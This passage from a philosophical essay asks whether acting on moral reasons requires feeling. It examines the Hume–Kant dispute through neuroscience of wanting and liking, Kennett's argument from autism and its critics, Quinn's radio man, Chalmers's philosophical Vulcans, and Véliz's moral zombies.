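These results are strong evidence against the idea that motivation just is felt pleasure. If it were, changing one would always change the other. The results count less against Hume, who thought that desire comes from the *prospect* of pleasure. A rat that runs faster on extra dopamine might be expecting more pleasure than it will get, and its facial reactions while eating would not show this.

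"Wanting" and "liking" are in quotation marks because they have technical meanings here. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that "wanting" in Berridge's sense need not involve a conscious goal. It therefore isn't the same as the finder's wanting to return the wallet to its owner. "Liking" is a reaction researchers can see on an animal's face, which is evidence of pleasure but not the pleasure itself.

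The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls doubts that pleasure and motivation are deeply separate. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that whatever makes something a reward explains both why an animal works to get it and the animal's emotion when it succeeds or fails. He thinks "wanting" describes only a learned tendency to approach things that signal a reward. If he is right, Berridge has separated pleasure from one kind of motivation, which might not be the kind that leads someone to take a wallet across town.

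### Feelings that people need only once

Feeling might also matter earlier in life, when people learn what counts as a reason. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. Roskies thinks people need this region to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, which would explain why adults like EVR can still answer moral questions.

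The finder could have needed feelings in the same way. Perhaps shame taught her as a child that other people's things matter, and she can now act on what she learned without feeling anything. Hume's account of custom allows for this, as does Kant's early proposal that parents use shame to train children. On this view, we can't tell from her calm on the train whether she could have become honest without ever feeling shame.

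But EVR had learned all this too, and had behaved well for years before his operation. If he had needed feelings only for learning, losing some of them then should have done little harm. So the damage must have removed something he still needed to act well. That may have been the feelings themselves, or some other link between judgement and action that runs through the same part of the brain, in which case his blunted emotions were a separate injury.

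## Does the autism argument against Hume survive?

EVR lost some of his feelings and then behaved badly. Jeanette Kennett argues against Hume from the opposite kind of case, people who supposedly lack a feeling that Hume thought morality needs, and who care about morality anyway. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* she compares autistic people with psychopaths. Her argument goes roughly like this:

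1. Psychopaths are amoral, meaning that moral considerations don't matter to them. A common explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people lack empathy too.
3. But many autistic people do care about acting rightly.
4. So a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral, and people can care about acting rightly without empathy.
5. What autistic people have and psychopaths lack is "reverence for reason", a concern to find out what they have reason to do and to do it.
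6. Reverence for reason is therefore the core moral motive, and Kant was right about moral agency.

"Reverence" is another translation of Kant's *Achtung*. Kennett limits the argument to autistic people she calls "high-functioning", which leaves out those with an intellectual disability or severe difficulties with language.

One of Kennett's examples is Jim Sinclair, an autistic person who describes meeting someone who was sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that some action would be "better than nothing", but didn't know which. The person was in no state to answer questions, but Sinclair eventually realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks that Sinclair saw the distress as a reason to act, and worked out what to do from an "explicit concern to do the right thing".

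Few people dispute the third premise. Dana Nelkin's *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency*, for example, accepts that many autistic people have moral understanding and that others are right to hold them accountable.

There is also some evidence for Kennett's explanation of psychopaths. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, reports that psychopaths can't set realistic goals or stick to them, and that they ignore consequences in ways that harm themselves. A weak response to reasons of every kind would make someone careless about his own future, but a lack of concern for other people wouldn't. On the other hand, psychopaths lack much more than empathy. Bollard cites the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who thought that they rarely feel real grief, deep joy or consistent indignation, and they also show no remorse. A sentimentalist can therefore say that psychopaths are amoral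 because they don't feel guilt or indignation, whereas autistic people do feel these emotions and so aren't amoral.

### Where Hume needs sympathy

Feeling includes much more than empathy. Guilt, for example, is a feeling, but it doesn't consist in sharing what someone else feels. The finder of the wallet had no pity for its owner, and Hume could explain what she did without mentioning pity. Even if the first four steps of Kennett's argument are sound, the fifth doesn't follow. Kennett would also have to show that no other feeling explains why autistic people care about acting rightly.

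Hume does give sympathy a large part in morality, though. He uses "sympathy" to mean the process by which one person comes to share another's passion. You see a man wince and infer that he is in pain, which gives you an idea of his pain. The idea then becomes livelier until it turns into an impression, and you feel some of the pain yourself.

Hume uses sympathy mainly to explain moral approval. He thinks people first adopt rules about property out of self-interest, because everyone is better off when possessions are secure. They later come to disapprove of thefts that don't harm them because they sympathise with the victims. People sympathise more with friends than with strangers, so they have to correct for this. According to *Caring and Empathy* (Driver 2010), Hume thinks they do so by judging from a "general point of view" that leaves out their own biases as far as possible.

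An autistic finder who had never shared another person's feelings could still return the wallet from a trained regard for honesty, so she isn't a counterexample to Hume's account of motives. But she might be a counterexample to his account of approval. If her parents taught her that keeping other people's things is wrong, Hume can say that her judgement rests on their sympathy. If she worked it out for herself, he has a problem. Kennett claims that autistic people can "develop or discover moral rules and principles of conduct for themselves by reasoning", which is her most serious challenge to Hume. But it counts against him only if the people who do this really lack sympathy.

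### Not understanding or not caring?

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. Kennett describes empathy as imagining another person's state of mind, which then causes a similar emotion. On this description, anyone who has trouble imagining another person's state of mind will also have trouble sharing the emotion. Bollard argues that a person can have one kind of empathy without the other, and that autistic people mostly have trouble with the cognitive kind.

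In one study that Bollard cites, Isabel Dziobek and colleagues asked participants to work out what people in photographs were thinking or feeling. Autistic participants did worse than the comparison group. But when the researchers told them the right answers, they responded to the pictures with as much emotion as the others.

Marian Sigman and colleagues had parents play with their children and pretend to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely than the other children to notice that anything was wrong, but when they did notice, they reacted emotionally and offered comfort just as often. The comforting makes this good evidence, because a child who merely knew that a parent was hurt wouldn't have to do anything about it.

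Temple Grandin, an autistic woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks visited and wrote about, shows the same pattern. When Sacks arrived tired and thirsty after a long journey, she didn't notice or offer him a drink. But she was deeply affected when he later told her about a young man with Tourette's syndrome whose violent tics had led him to gouge out his own eyes. Sinclair describes the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring". Bollard compares it to that of children blind from birth, who may also fail to respond to other people's feelings because they can't see their faces, though nobody would conclude that these children don't care.

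Psychopaths have the opposite problem. In a study by James Blair and colleagues, 25 psychopaths understood story characters' states of mind as well as 25 other people did. But psychopaths' bodies respond unusually weakly to the sight and sound of distress. When an interviewer asked one psychopath whether he felt bad about hurting people, he compared it to squashing a bug.

Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith, in *Autism, Morality and Empathy* (2008), also doubt that autism is a clear challenge to Hume. They raise the possibility that autistic people respond to others' emotions but have trouble managing their own response. A person who leaves the room when someone starts crying may be feeling too much, even if she looks indifferent. Many autistic writers object to blaming misunderstandings on the autistic person alone, since other people often misread autistic people too.

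So Kennett's second premise is false as a general claim. Autistic people and psychopaths differ in affective empathy as well as in their concern for reasons, so Bollard is right that comparing them can't show which difference matters.

It doesn't follow that affective empathy is necessary for moral concern. To show that it isn't necessary, Kennett needs only one person who cares about acting rightly and isn't moved by other people's feelings. Autistic people vary widely, and a study that finds normal responses on average can't rule out such a person. In *Feeling for others*, Heidi Maibom argues that someone who can feel neither empathy nor sympathy can still be motivated not to harm people. But Kennett would have to find such a person and examine them closely, because a diagnosis of autism is poor evidence that someone lacks affective empathy.

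### "I felt nothing"

If the autistic finder says she felt nothing when she returned the wallet, her report is weaker evidence than it seems, because many autistic people have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. *Investigating alexithymia in autism* (2019), by Emily Kinnaird, Catherine Stewart and Kate Tchanturia, combined the results of earlier studies and found alexithymia in about half of autistic participants, compared with about 5% of the others.

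An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that everyone who returns a wallet feels something faint. Of the people with alexithymia, 80% fail to identify it and say they felt nothing, and 20% of other people do the same. Then:

- among autistic people, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% say they felt nothing;
- among other people, 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23% say so.

Even if everyone had felt something, autistic people would report feeling nothing about twice as often as non-autistic people. Someone who took these reports at face value would wrongly conclude that autistic people often act on moral reasons without feeling.

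Feelings that people can't name might also affect what they think. Brewer and colleagues point out that people's emotional response to an imagined action can influence how acceptable they judge it to be. If the finder felt slightly sick at the thought of keeping the money, this could have made her more confident that keeping it was wrong, even if she would have described the feeling afterwards as hunger.

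Alexithymia gives sentimentalists little more than this. It is a reason to distrust some reports of feeling nothing, but not a reason to think that the people who made them felt something. It also doesn't apply to the half of autistic people who don't have it. If one of them is usually good at describing her feelings and says she felt nothing about the wallet, her report is as reliable as anyone's.

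Sinclair doesn't report feeling nothing. Bollard says that the grieving person's distress affected Sinclair emotionally, but in the passage she quotes, Sinclair mentions only what was hard to work out. Kennett's interpretation has the same weakness, because Sinclair doesn't state a motive in the passage.

### What moved Sinclair?

Bollard suggests three motives that would fit the story, only the first of which is reverence for reason. Sinclair may have wanted to do the right thing, whatever it was, as Kennett thinks. Or Sinclair may have wanted to do what people normally do when someone cries, since many autistic people try hard to pass as non-autistic. Or Sinclair may have been moved by the tears and wanted to comfort the person.

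The three motives would lead to different behaviour in other circumstances. Suppose Sinclair had learned that people in that town always walk past strangers who are crying. Someone who wanted to fit in would walk on, while someone who wanted to give comfort would stay. Or suppose that the only comforting thing to say was a lie about how a relative had died. Someone who wanted only to comfort would tell the lie, while someone who wanted to do right would at least hesitate. Sinclair's remark that something would be "better than nothing" suggests a concern with whether the action would help. That makes fitting in the least likely motive, but we can't tell from the remark which of the other two Sinclair had.

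Kennett also discusses how Grandin learned to predict what people would do by storing memories of their past behavior, like a library of videotapes, and replaying them to find patterns. Kennett calls this method "cold" because it makes no essential use of emotion. It shows that a person can learn what others need without sharing their feelings. But a confidence trickster could use the same method to choose his victims, so it doesn't show why Grandin wanted to know what others needed.

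Michael Slote, a sentimentalist who thinks morality requires empathy, prefers the second of Bollard's motives. In a passage Driver quotes, he says some autistic people may have empathy after all, and mentions their attachment to animals. He thinks the people in Kennett's examples mostly want to fit in or to please those around them, which isn't a moral motive. This could be true of some of them, but it is a bad explanation of someone like the finder, who was alone with the wallet and had nobody to please.

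### A passion for order

The main debate about Kennett's argument took place in the third volume of *Moral Psychology*, a 2008 collection of papers and replies. Miller's review of the collection, *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, reports that Victoria McGeer agrees with Kennett that autistic people can be moral agents without empathy. But McGeer thinks their moral concern rests on another feeling, a strong desire for order.

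In McGeer's view, autistic people find the social world confusing and manage it by looking for simple principles behind the rules they come across. They then want people to follow the rules, often without much sense of what the rules are for. They use reason to find the rules, but they care about the rules because they care about order. This makes them Humean agents with an unusual passion. Similarly, she thinks everyone respects reason because it helps them pursue ends they already care about.

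More tentatively, she proposes that moral agency draws on three kinds of concern:

- compassion for other people;
- concern with one's social position and with how society is organised;
- concern with "cosmic" structure, or one's place in the order of things as a whole.

People can combine these in different proportions and still be moral agents. An autistic person may have little of the first and a lot of the third, while psychopaths don't seem to have all three.

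Kennett replies that McGeer's third concern might just be a form of reverence for reason. She says rational beings want to "understand what we do, and to do what we can understand ourselves doing". A person with this wish will look for principles and be troubled by inconsistency, which is the behaviour McGeer attributes to a love of order. Kennett's reply is close to Velleman's idea that everyone who acts desires to act in accordance with reasons, and it has the same weakness, since a thief can fully understand what he is doing.

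McGeer can also reply that Kennett has only renamed an affect. If people are distressed when things don't make sense and relieved when they do, the wish to understand looks like one of their passions. Kennett can accept this, because she thinks an emotional concern for other people can itself manifest responsiveness to reasons, as Scholten van Aschat (2025) reports in *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’*. So both can accept that autistic people have strong feelings about rules. They disagree about whether those feelings come from recognising reasons or make the reasons matter, which is the old dispute between Kant and Hume about the source of a feeling.

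Maibom raises a different objection to McGeer. She can't see how a concern with cosmic order would lead to moral action, or to the wish that "the little things be done in the right way". A person can be fascinated by the order of the planets and still keep a lost wallet. Maibom thinks McGeer's second concern, with society and one's place in it, better explains the autistic passion for order.

Maibom's more serious charge, according to Scholten van Aschat, is that McGeer has become a rationalist. McGeer allows that autistic people can set aside their own desires for the sake of larger ends. Maibom argues that their action is then moral because they can see those ends as reasons, which is what Kennett and Kant say. Scholten van Aschat thinks the charge also applies to several other sentimentalists, including Maibom herself. He suggests that if reason can already pick out the right ends and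 put them above a person's own interests, adding a feeling to supply the motivation may be redundant.

Maibom's charge holds only if McGeer thinks that reason discovers which ends are *worth* pursuing. Hume accepted that reason can discover what the rules are and what following them would achieve. If the finder loves order and works out by reason that a wallet belongs with its owner, McGeer can remain a Humean. But then it is partly luck that her love of order leads her to act well. In a country where the law let officials seize the property of a despised minority, a love of order might lead her to hand the wallet to the police because its owner belonged to that minority. If McGeer says that an autistic person would see that this law is wrong, she has to explain how, and a love of order doesn't explain it. She could appeal to compassion, since she doesn't deny that autistic people may have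 some, but then she would be relying on the feeling she set out to do without.

Whether autistic people would object to such a law is partly an empirical question. Psychologists often test whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most people think that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting a classmate would still be wrong. Someone who cared only about order should treat the two rules alike. De Vignemont and Frith say it isn't clear that autistic people draw this distinction. If they do, McGeer's explanation is harder to defend. Kennett has less reason to describe their concern as moral if they don't.

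Scholten van Aschat's claim that the feeling is redundant is harder to accept. The apathetic patient KD knew he needed an income and did nothing about it, so a person can identify an end without being moved to pursue it, at least where prudence is concerned. Scholten van Aschat also says that moral understanding "without this moral feeling remains insufficient for moral motivation". The rationalism he defends therefore already includes something Kant calls a feeling, so he can't object to sentimentalists merely for adding one.

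### Some feeling, or sympathy?

De Vignemont and Frith set out the problem as four claims that can't all be true. People who have replied to Kennett differ in which of these claims they reject.

| Claim | Who rejects or doubts it |
| --- | --- |
| Empathy is the only source of morality | Kennett, McGeer, Driver |
| People with no empathy should have no morality | Kennett, McGeer, Driver |
| Autistic people lack empathy | Bollard; Slote, for some of them; de Vignemont and Frith |
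| Autistic people have a sense of morality | Slote, for Kennett's examples; de Vignemont and Frith have doubts |

Bollard defends the claim that morality needs sympathy by arguing that autistic people, who were supposed to lack sympathy, have it. McGeer and Driver give up that claim and argue only that morality needs some kind of affect. Evidence for this weaker claim doesn't support the stronger one. If McGeer is right that a love of order can take the place of compassion, then sympathy isn't necessary, as Kennett said.

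Driver distinguishes four things that people call empathy:

- putting yourself in someone else's position, which a swindler also has to do;
- catching someone's emotion from them;
- feeling what you think would be appropriate to their situation, such as sadness for someone who doesn't yet know that he is dying;
- feeling *for* someone, which she calls sympathy.

Driver thinks that sentimentalists don't need the second, and that it can get in the way. A doctor who has to decide which casualties to treat first must damp down her responses, or despair would overwhelm her. In Driver's view, sentimentalists need people to *care* about what is good. Caring about doing the right thing is enough, even for someone with no close relationships. Autistic people do care, she says, but they often have trouble getting the information they need to act on it.

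Driver adds a second condition that she takes from Hume. People, unlike animals, can reflect on their own feelings and approve or disapprove of them. Someone who notices that she is angrier with a stranger than she would be with a friend can decide that her anger is unfair. Driver thinks autistic people meet this condition too, because they care whether they care in the right way.

This is the most promising sentimentalist reply, since it doesn't depend on finding hidden empathy or on treating moral concern as tidiness. But "caring about doing the right thing" also describes what Kennett calls reverence for reason well. Driver distinguishes the two by treating caring as a matter of desire. In her view, reason isn't the source of people's basic desires, though it helps to regulate the desires that depend on them. She ends by saying that a sentimentalist "simply holds that the basis for normative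 commitment is desire". Smith and Velleman also give desire an important place, and neither requires the desire to be felt. Driver may have defended only the claim that moral agents need a motivational state, which Kennett has no reason to deny.

### Hume, Kant and the autistic finder

Whether the autistic person who returned the wallet is a counterexample to anyone's view depends on what she lacks. She might have plenty of feelings of her own but never share other people's. She might have felt nothing when she returned this wallet, but would have felt guilty if she had kept it. Or she might have been unable to feel anything about it, whatever had happened.

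| | She has no sympathy | She felt nothing at the time | She could feel nothing about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hume | Right about her motive, perhaps wrong about her approval of honesty | Wrong, unless she overlooked a faint feeling | Wrong |
| Affectivist Kant | No difficulty | Wrong, unless she overlooked a faint feeling | Wrong |
| Intellectualist Kant | No difficulty | Right about what moved her, wrong that everyone feels respect | The same |

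If "feeling" means a felt episode, Hume and the affectivist Kant would both say that an autistic person who acts on moral reasons feels something. If she says that she doesn't, both could cite alexithymia as a reason to doubt her. If she really felt nothing, she would refute them both. Kennett can therefore use such a person to support Kant against Hume only by reading Kant as an intellectualist. Even an intellectualist would have to admit that Kant was wrong to think that anyone who recognises the law must feel respect.

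In the dispositional sense, the evidence favours Hume and Kant alike. Bollard says autistic people are highly motivated to follow rules and concerned that others do too, so it would be surprising if they never minded when someone broke one. This is evidence that they are disposed to feel something about right and wrong, though it doesn't show whether custom or reason produced the disposition. It also supports Sinhababu's version of Hume, on which the finder could care a great deal about the owner's property and feel nothing as long as her walk to his house went smoothly.

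If Hume requires only a motivational state, neither kind of Kantian denies that she had one, so no case of autism could decide between the Kantians and Hume on this reading.

Kennett's best case against Hume is therefore in the first column. Hume, unlike Kant, makes sympathy the source of moral approval. If some autistic people have worked out moral principles without ever sharing another person's feelings, Hume's explanation of approval is wrong for them, and Kant's might be right.

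But Kant does see a use for sympathy. In a passage from the *Metaphysics of Morals* that Bollard quotes, he says people have an indirect duty to cultivate their compassionate feelings, and shouldn't avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves pain. He says nature gave people these feelings "to do what the representation of duty alone might not accomplish". This is awkward for intellectualists, though they can reply that compassion helps people who recognise a duty but would otherwise fail to act on it.

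Bollard uses the passage to argue that affective empathy is a crucial part of acting from reverence for reason. She cites Barbara Herman's point that correct principles won't make you helpful if you can't see that someone is in pain. Herman is right, but seeing that someone is in pain mostly takes cognitive empathy, and Bollard has argued that a person can have one kind of empathy without the other. An autistic person can also ask whether someone is in pain, or use a method like Grandin's. Affective empathy may still help by drawing people's attention to suffering they would otherwise ignore, but this is a smaller role than Bollard gives it. By contrast, *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* argues that compassion in Kant's sense has less to do with feeling than people think, and that Kantians can therefore count neurodiverse people as virtuous when traditional accounts of virtue would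 exclude them.

### What would refute sentimentalism now?

Slote's reply should make sentimentalists the most uneasy. He counts an autistic person who acts well and shows signs of empathy as support for his theory, but if another acts well and shows none, he says that the motive wasn't really moral. A lack of empathy would then be enough to disqualify any counterexample. Slote does have some independent evidence, since people who want to fit in behave differently when nobody is watching. But he needs to check for this difference in each case, and to accept the result if someone without empathy behaves just as well in private.

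Taken together, the other replies have a similar problem. A sentimentalist who begins with sympathy can move to a love of order when sympathy seems to be missing, then to caring about what is right, and then to any desire at all. By then the theory is safe only because it has been reduced to the claim that people who act on moral reasons are motivated to do so. Critics made the same complaint about Hume's calm passions, that he could find one behind any action.

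But each step before the last could be wrong. McGeer's theory predicts that the autistic people who care most about morality will also care most about order in other things, like timetables and the arrangement of a room. It also predicts that they will follow a new rule as faithfully as an old one, even if the new rule is unfair. If caring in Driver's sense involves dispositions to feel, as caring usually does, people who care about doing right should be upset to find they have done wrong and relieved to find they haven't.

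Kennett's theory also has to make predictions that could turn out to be false. If she treats every affect that sentimentalists find in autistic people as an expression of reverence for reason, no discovery about their feelings could count against her. She could predict, for example, that autistic people's moral concern will follow their judgements about reasons even when this leaves things less orderly. An autistic person who loved rules but broke one on learning that it was unjust would be evidence for Kennett and against McGeer.

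To refute the claim that morality needs some feeling, Kennett would need someone who reliably acts on moral reasons, who can describe her feelings well in other parts of her life, and who is never troubled by doing wrong or by seeing others do it. Grandin, who was so affected by the story Sacks told her, doesn't seem to be such a person, and we can't tell from Sinclair's story about the grieving stranger whether Sinclair is.

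## Could a being without feelings be moved by reasons?

Everyone discussed so far had feelings, though EVR had lost some of his and a few autistic people may lack one kind. To ask whether a being with no feelings could act on a reason, philosophers have to imagine such a being, and Kant did so more than once.

### Kant on beings without sensibility

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that respect is an effect on a being's sensibility, its capacity to be affected by things, which includes feeling pleasure and pain. We therefore can't attribute respect to God or to any other being without sensibility. Kant says that sensibility couldn't get in the way of such a being's reason. A *holy will*, as he calls it in the *Groundwork*, necessarily wills what is right, so no "ought" applies to it and it needs no incentive.

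If God acts on the moral law and feels nothing, then reason can move a will without feeling. Affectivists can accept this, but they then have to say that human beings need the feeling of respect because of something particular to them, such as having inclinations that oppose the law. Hume can't accept it, because his argument implies that a being with perfect reason and no passions would never act, however much it knew.

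A holy will is a poor model for the person who found the wallet, because she could have kept it. A closer model would be a passenger who feels neither pleasure nor displeasure but isn't perfect. She works on malaria because she judges the work important, and the cash in the wallet would pay for some equipment. She also recognises that she ought to return the wallet. Does Kant's theory allow for such a being?

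The malaria researcher has never found anything agreeable, so she has no inclinations in Kant's sense. He might say that nothing could tempt her and that her will is therefore holy. That seems wrong, because her work gives her a motive to keep the money. Or he might deny that she would pursue her work. In students' notes from his metaphysics lectures in the 1770s, quoted in Chalmers's *Sentience and Moral Status*, he says that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would "cognize all objects without being moved by them". On this view she would leave the wallet on the seat, but she would also do no research. Kant said this before he had his theory of respect, though, and as a claim about all rational beings it is hard to reconcile with a God who acts without sensibility.

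If a being without feelings can be tempted, she needs a motive to resist, and the only moral incentive Kant describes is one she can't feel. This isn't a problem for intellectualists, who think recognising the law is enough. Affectivists have to say either that she couldn't exist or that she knows her duty but can't do it. The second answer conflicts with Kant's view that people can do what they ought to do. Affectivists should therefore deny that she is possible, which means arguing that nobody could have a goal like curing malaria without feelings.

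Kant also discusses beings that have ordinary feelings but no moral ones. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that the humanity of a "morally dead" person would dissolve into mere animality. In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, he describes a being that reasons superbly about how to get the most of what it wants but never suspects that there is a moral law. He adds that if the law weren't already in us, no amount of clever reasoning would lead us to it. So he doesn't think that moral motivation comes automatically with intelligence. But we can't infer from the footnote what the malaria researcher would do, because she is aware of the law and has no inclinations, the reverse of the being Kant describes.

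### The man who turns on radios

Even if she does take the wallet back, she might not be acting for a reason, because people can be moved to do things they see no point in. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he doesn't want to hear anything. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that someone in this state acts on purpose. He goes into a room if he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes they are wired with explosives. On the view that a desire is just a disposition to act, he wants radios to be on. But Quinn thought that the state gives him no reason to turn one on, not even a weak one.

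A "reason" here is something that makes an action sensible, given what the person has to go on. Smithies and Weiss defend Quinn's verdict that the man's tendency to turn on radios gives him no reason to do it. They hold that a person has a reason in this sense only if it would be rational for him, on reflection, to believe that he has it. When the man reflects on why he keeps turning on radios, he finds that he doesn't enjoy it and that it helps nobody. He can discover his tendency only by watching what he does, and a tendency to do something doesn't count in favor of doing it.

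Quinn thought the radio man lacks the thought that there is something good about turning on radios. Smithies and Weiss think he instead lacks affective experience, since he neither feels drawn to a radio's being on nor minds its being off. They point out that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food although it has no beliefs about value. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery out of sympathy while believing that this is wrong, and they think his sympathy gives him a good reason to help. They also say that if the radio man irrationally came to believe that radios are better on than off, he would still have no reason to turn one on.

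Smithies and Weiss compare feelings to perception. If you see a cup on the table, you have a reason to believe that it is there, and you don't need another reason to back up what you see. In their view, feeling drawn to something gives you a reason to pursue it in the same way. They use this to argue about *basic* desires, which are desires that a person doesn't have for any further reason:

1. Basic desires give people reasons to act without needing support from further reasons.
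2. Only feelings of attraction and aversion, or dispositions to have them, can do this.
3. So basic desires are feelings of attraction and aversion, or dispositions to have them.

The malaria researcher would then have no basic desires. But Smithies and Weiss allow that some reasons have another source. They grant that someone who sees a person suffering and feels nothing about it may still have a reason to help, because she has reason to believe that relieving suffering is worthwhile, and she may be able to know this without relying on experience. They also grant that a creature with no affective experience could be motivated exactly as we are. Together, these concessions allow the malaria researcher to have a good reason to return the wallet and to be moved to return it. Smithies and Weiss would need to show that the reason can't be what moves her, and the radio case doesn't show that.

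The radio man lacks both the feeling and the thought, so we can't tell from his case which of them he needs. We can give them to him one at a time. Suppose he learns that the sound of a radio keeps burglars away from empty houses, and judges, on good grounds, that his neighbours' safety matters. He still feels nothing, but turning on their radios now makes sense.

Suppose he has no such thought but feels strongly attracted to the idea of a radio being on. Quinn would probably say this is only an odd craving. Smithies and Weiss reply that attraction makes its object seem good, while a mere compulsion doesn't. Someone who is about to vomit feels an irresistible urge without finding the prospect attractive. The distinction is fair, but it commits them to saying that a yen to drink a can of paint gives a person some reason to drink it, though there is a much stronger reason not to. Even if they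 are right about attraction, the burglar example suggests that a well-founded judgement can make an action sensible without any attraction.

### The felt pull of a reason

Feeling might instead be necessary for seeing something as a moral reason. In *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, Coetsee argues that people originally grasp moral reasons by feeling directed by them. In one example, a shopper loves steak and has no appetite for tofu, but as she thinks about what she has learned about how farms treat animals, she feels called on to buy the tofu.

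Coetsee suggests that this pull is moral because its authority seems not to depend on what the person who feels it wants. If you stop wanting to go for a drive tomorrow, you no longer have that reason to take the car to the mechanic today. But your reason to take a lonely neighbour to a baseball game seems to remain even if you stop wanting to be kind. This description is close to Kant's account of respect, but it leaves out the humiliation.

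Coetsee tries to show that the feeling is essential by imagining a man, Silas, who sees someone punch Benvolio in the eye. In one version, Silas tries to stop the fight because other people's pain makes him itch. In the other, an expert has taught him the correct moral theory. Silas works out that helping Benvolio is the moral thing to do, but he doesn't feel that Benvolio's pain has any bearing on what he should do. Coetsee concludes that neither version of Silas grasps the pain as a moral reason to help.

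The itch example is less convincing than it looks. Coetsee means Silas to have the same dispositions as someone who cares about Benvolio and to differ only in what he feels. But a man who wanted to get rid of an itch would be just as happy with a cream, while someone who cared about Benvolio would not. If we add that Silas would refuse the cream and go on trying to help, it is no longer clear that the itch moves him.

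The Silas who has learned the theory is a better example, but he may lack motivation as well as a feeling. If he regularly acted on his conclusions against his own interests, and changed what he did when someone showed him a mistake, it would be harder to say what he had failed to grasp.

Coetsee requires less than Smithies and Weiss do. On Coetsee's view, the pull is a feeling, but it doesn't have to be pleasant or unpleasant. Coetsee allows that a God whom nothing can affect, or "a Spock-like, stoic Kantian", might appreciate moral reasons without emotion, because both are conscious. The malaria researcher might therefore meet Coetsee's requirement.

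People don't need to feel the pull every time they treat something as a reason. Someone who has seen red can later think about red without seeing it, and in the same way the finder could treat the owner's claim as a reason without feeling anything on the train. The pull doesn't guarantee action either, since an evil demon might feel it and always refuse. Coetsee says being motivated is like answering yes to a request, which is close to Walschots's reading of Kant.

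### Vulcans

Chalmers calls beings like the malaria researcher *philosophical Vulcans*, after the Vulcans of *Star Trek*. Philosophical Vulcans are conscious, and they perceive, think and act, but they never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The Vulcans on television don't qualify, because they have emotions they've learned to control. As far as Chalmers knows, no human being qualifies either. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who doesn't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings.

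In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies warns that imagining a Vulcan takes more than removing bodily sensations, because a being without them could still have feelings. He adapts an example of an injured motorcyclist who feels no sensations because of a powerful anaesthetic, but who is pleased to have survived. A Vulcan couldn't be pleased even about surviving. Smithies thinks a Vulcan couldn't feel a desire either, because feeling a desire involves pleasure at the thought of getting something or displeasure at the thought of not getting it. He accepts, though, that people can consciously judge something to be good or bad without any such feeling.

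Smithies and Chalmers disagree mainly about whether Vulcans matter morally, which is also the question in Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, but they also disagree about what could move a Vulcan. Chalmers thinks a Vulcan could aim to advance science or help the people around it because it judges these goals important and that judgement motivates it. He calls desires based on affect "Humean" and desires based on judgements of value "Kantian", though he admits that the labels probably don't match what Hume and Kant thought. They certainly don't match Kant on the affectivist reading, which holds that desires based on judgements of value need a feeling too.

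Chalmers offers two pieces of evidence that motivation doesn't need affect. People do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure, and neuroscientists have found that wanting and liking can occur separately. Neither shows that a Vulcan, a being with no affect at all, could be motivated. Smithies and Weiss give the example of someone who wants to take cod liver oil, without feeling positive about it, because she wants to avoid joint pain. Many everyday desires may depend on felt desires in this way, and a Vulcan has none. The rats in the neuroscience experiments could still like their food, so they didn't lack affect.

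Chalmers says that if motivation can occur without affect, it is hard to see why it couldn't occur in a being with no capacity for affect. But motivation that occurs without affect might still depend on a capacity for affect. Similarly, people can buy a coat on credit today, but it doesn't follow that they could do so if nobody ever had any money.

Chalmers's description of the Vulcans is more persuasive than this evidence. A Vulcan that tries one method after another to develop a vaccine, and gives up when it learns that the disease has died out, has a goal by any ordinary test. A Humean can object that nothing explains why the Vulcan's judgements move it, when the apathetic patient KD's judgements so often failed to move him. Chalmers could reply that KD's strokes had broken a link between judgement and action that works normally in Vulcans.

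Given his own view of causes, Hume can't call it impossible for reasons to move a being without feelings, such as a Vulcan. The possibility of Vulcans wouldn't show that he was wrong about human beings, but Vulcans would be an exception to the claim he set out to prove, that reason alone can never move any will.

Chalmers is inclined to say that the radio man does want to turn on radios and has some reason to, if not an especially good one. In any case, he says, Vulcans differ from the radio man because they judge their ends to be important. Smithies replies that a judgement of value can't justify an action by itself. An unjustified judgement justifies nothing, and a justified one only passes on the justification it rests on. Chalmers answers that we could say the same about mathematical beliefs. They may rest on something that simply seems true, or they may support one another, and beliefs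 about value may be justified in the same ways.

This is a good answer to Smithies, but it leaves open how a Vulcan would acquire its values. A being that had never found anything good or bad might still come to see that some things matter, or it might only learn to use the word "important" as others do. The effects of early damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex give some support to the second possibility, but that damage affects more than feeling, and Vulcans needn't develop as humans do.

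### Moral zombies and language models

A Vulcan still has experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks about beings with none. A moral zombie would behave exactly like a human being, giving to charity on one day and betraying a friend on another, but there would be nothing it is like to be one. Its actions would have moral effects, but so does a hurricane. Véliz thinks that computer algorithms resemble moral zombies in some respects, and that neither can be a moral agent. Part of her argument goes like this:

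1. A being that can't feel can't value anything.
2. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
3. Algorithms don't feel.
4. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons.

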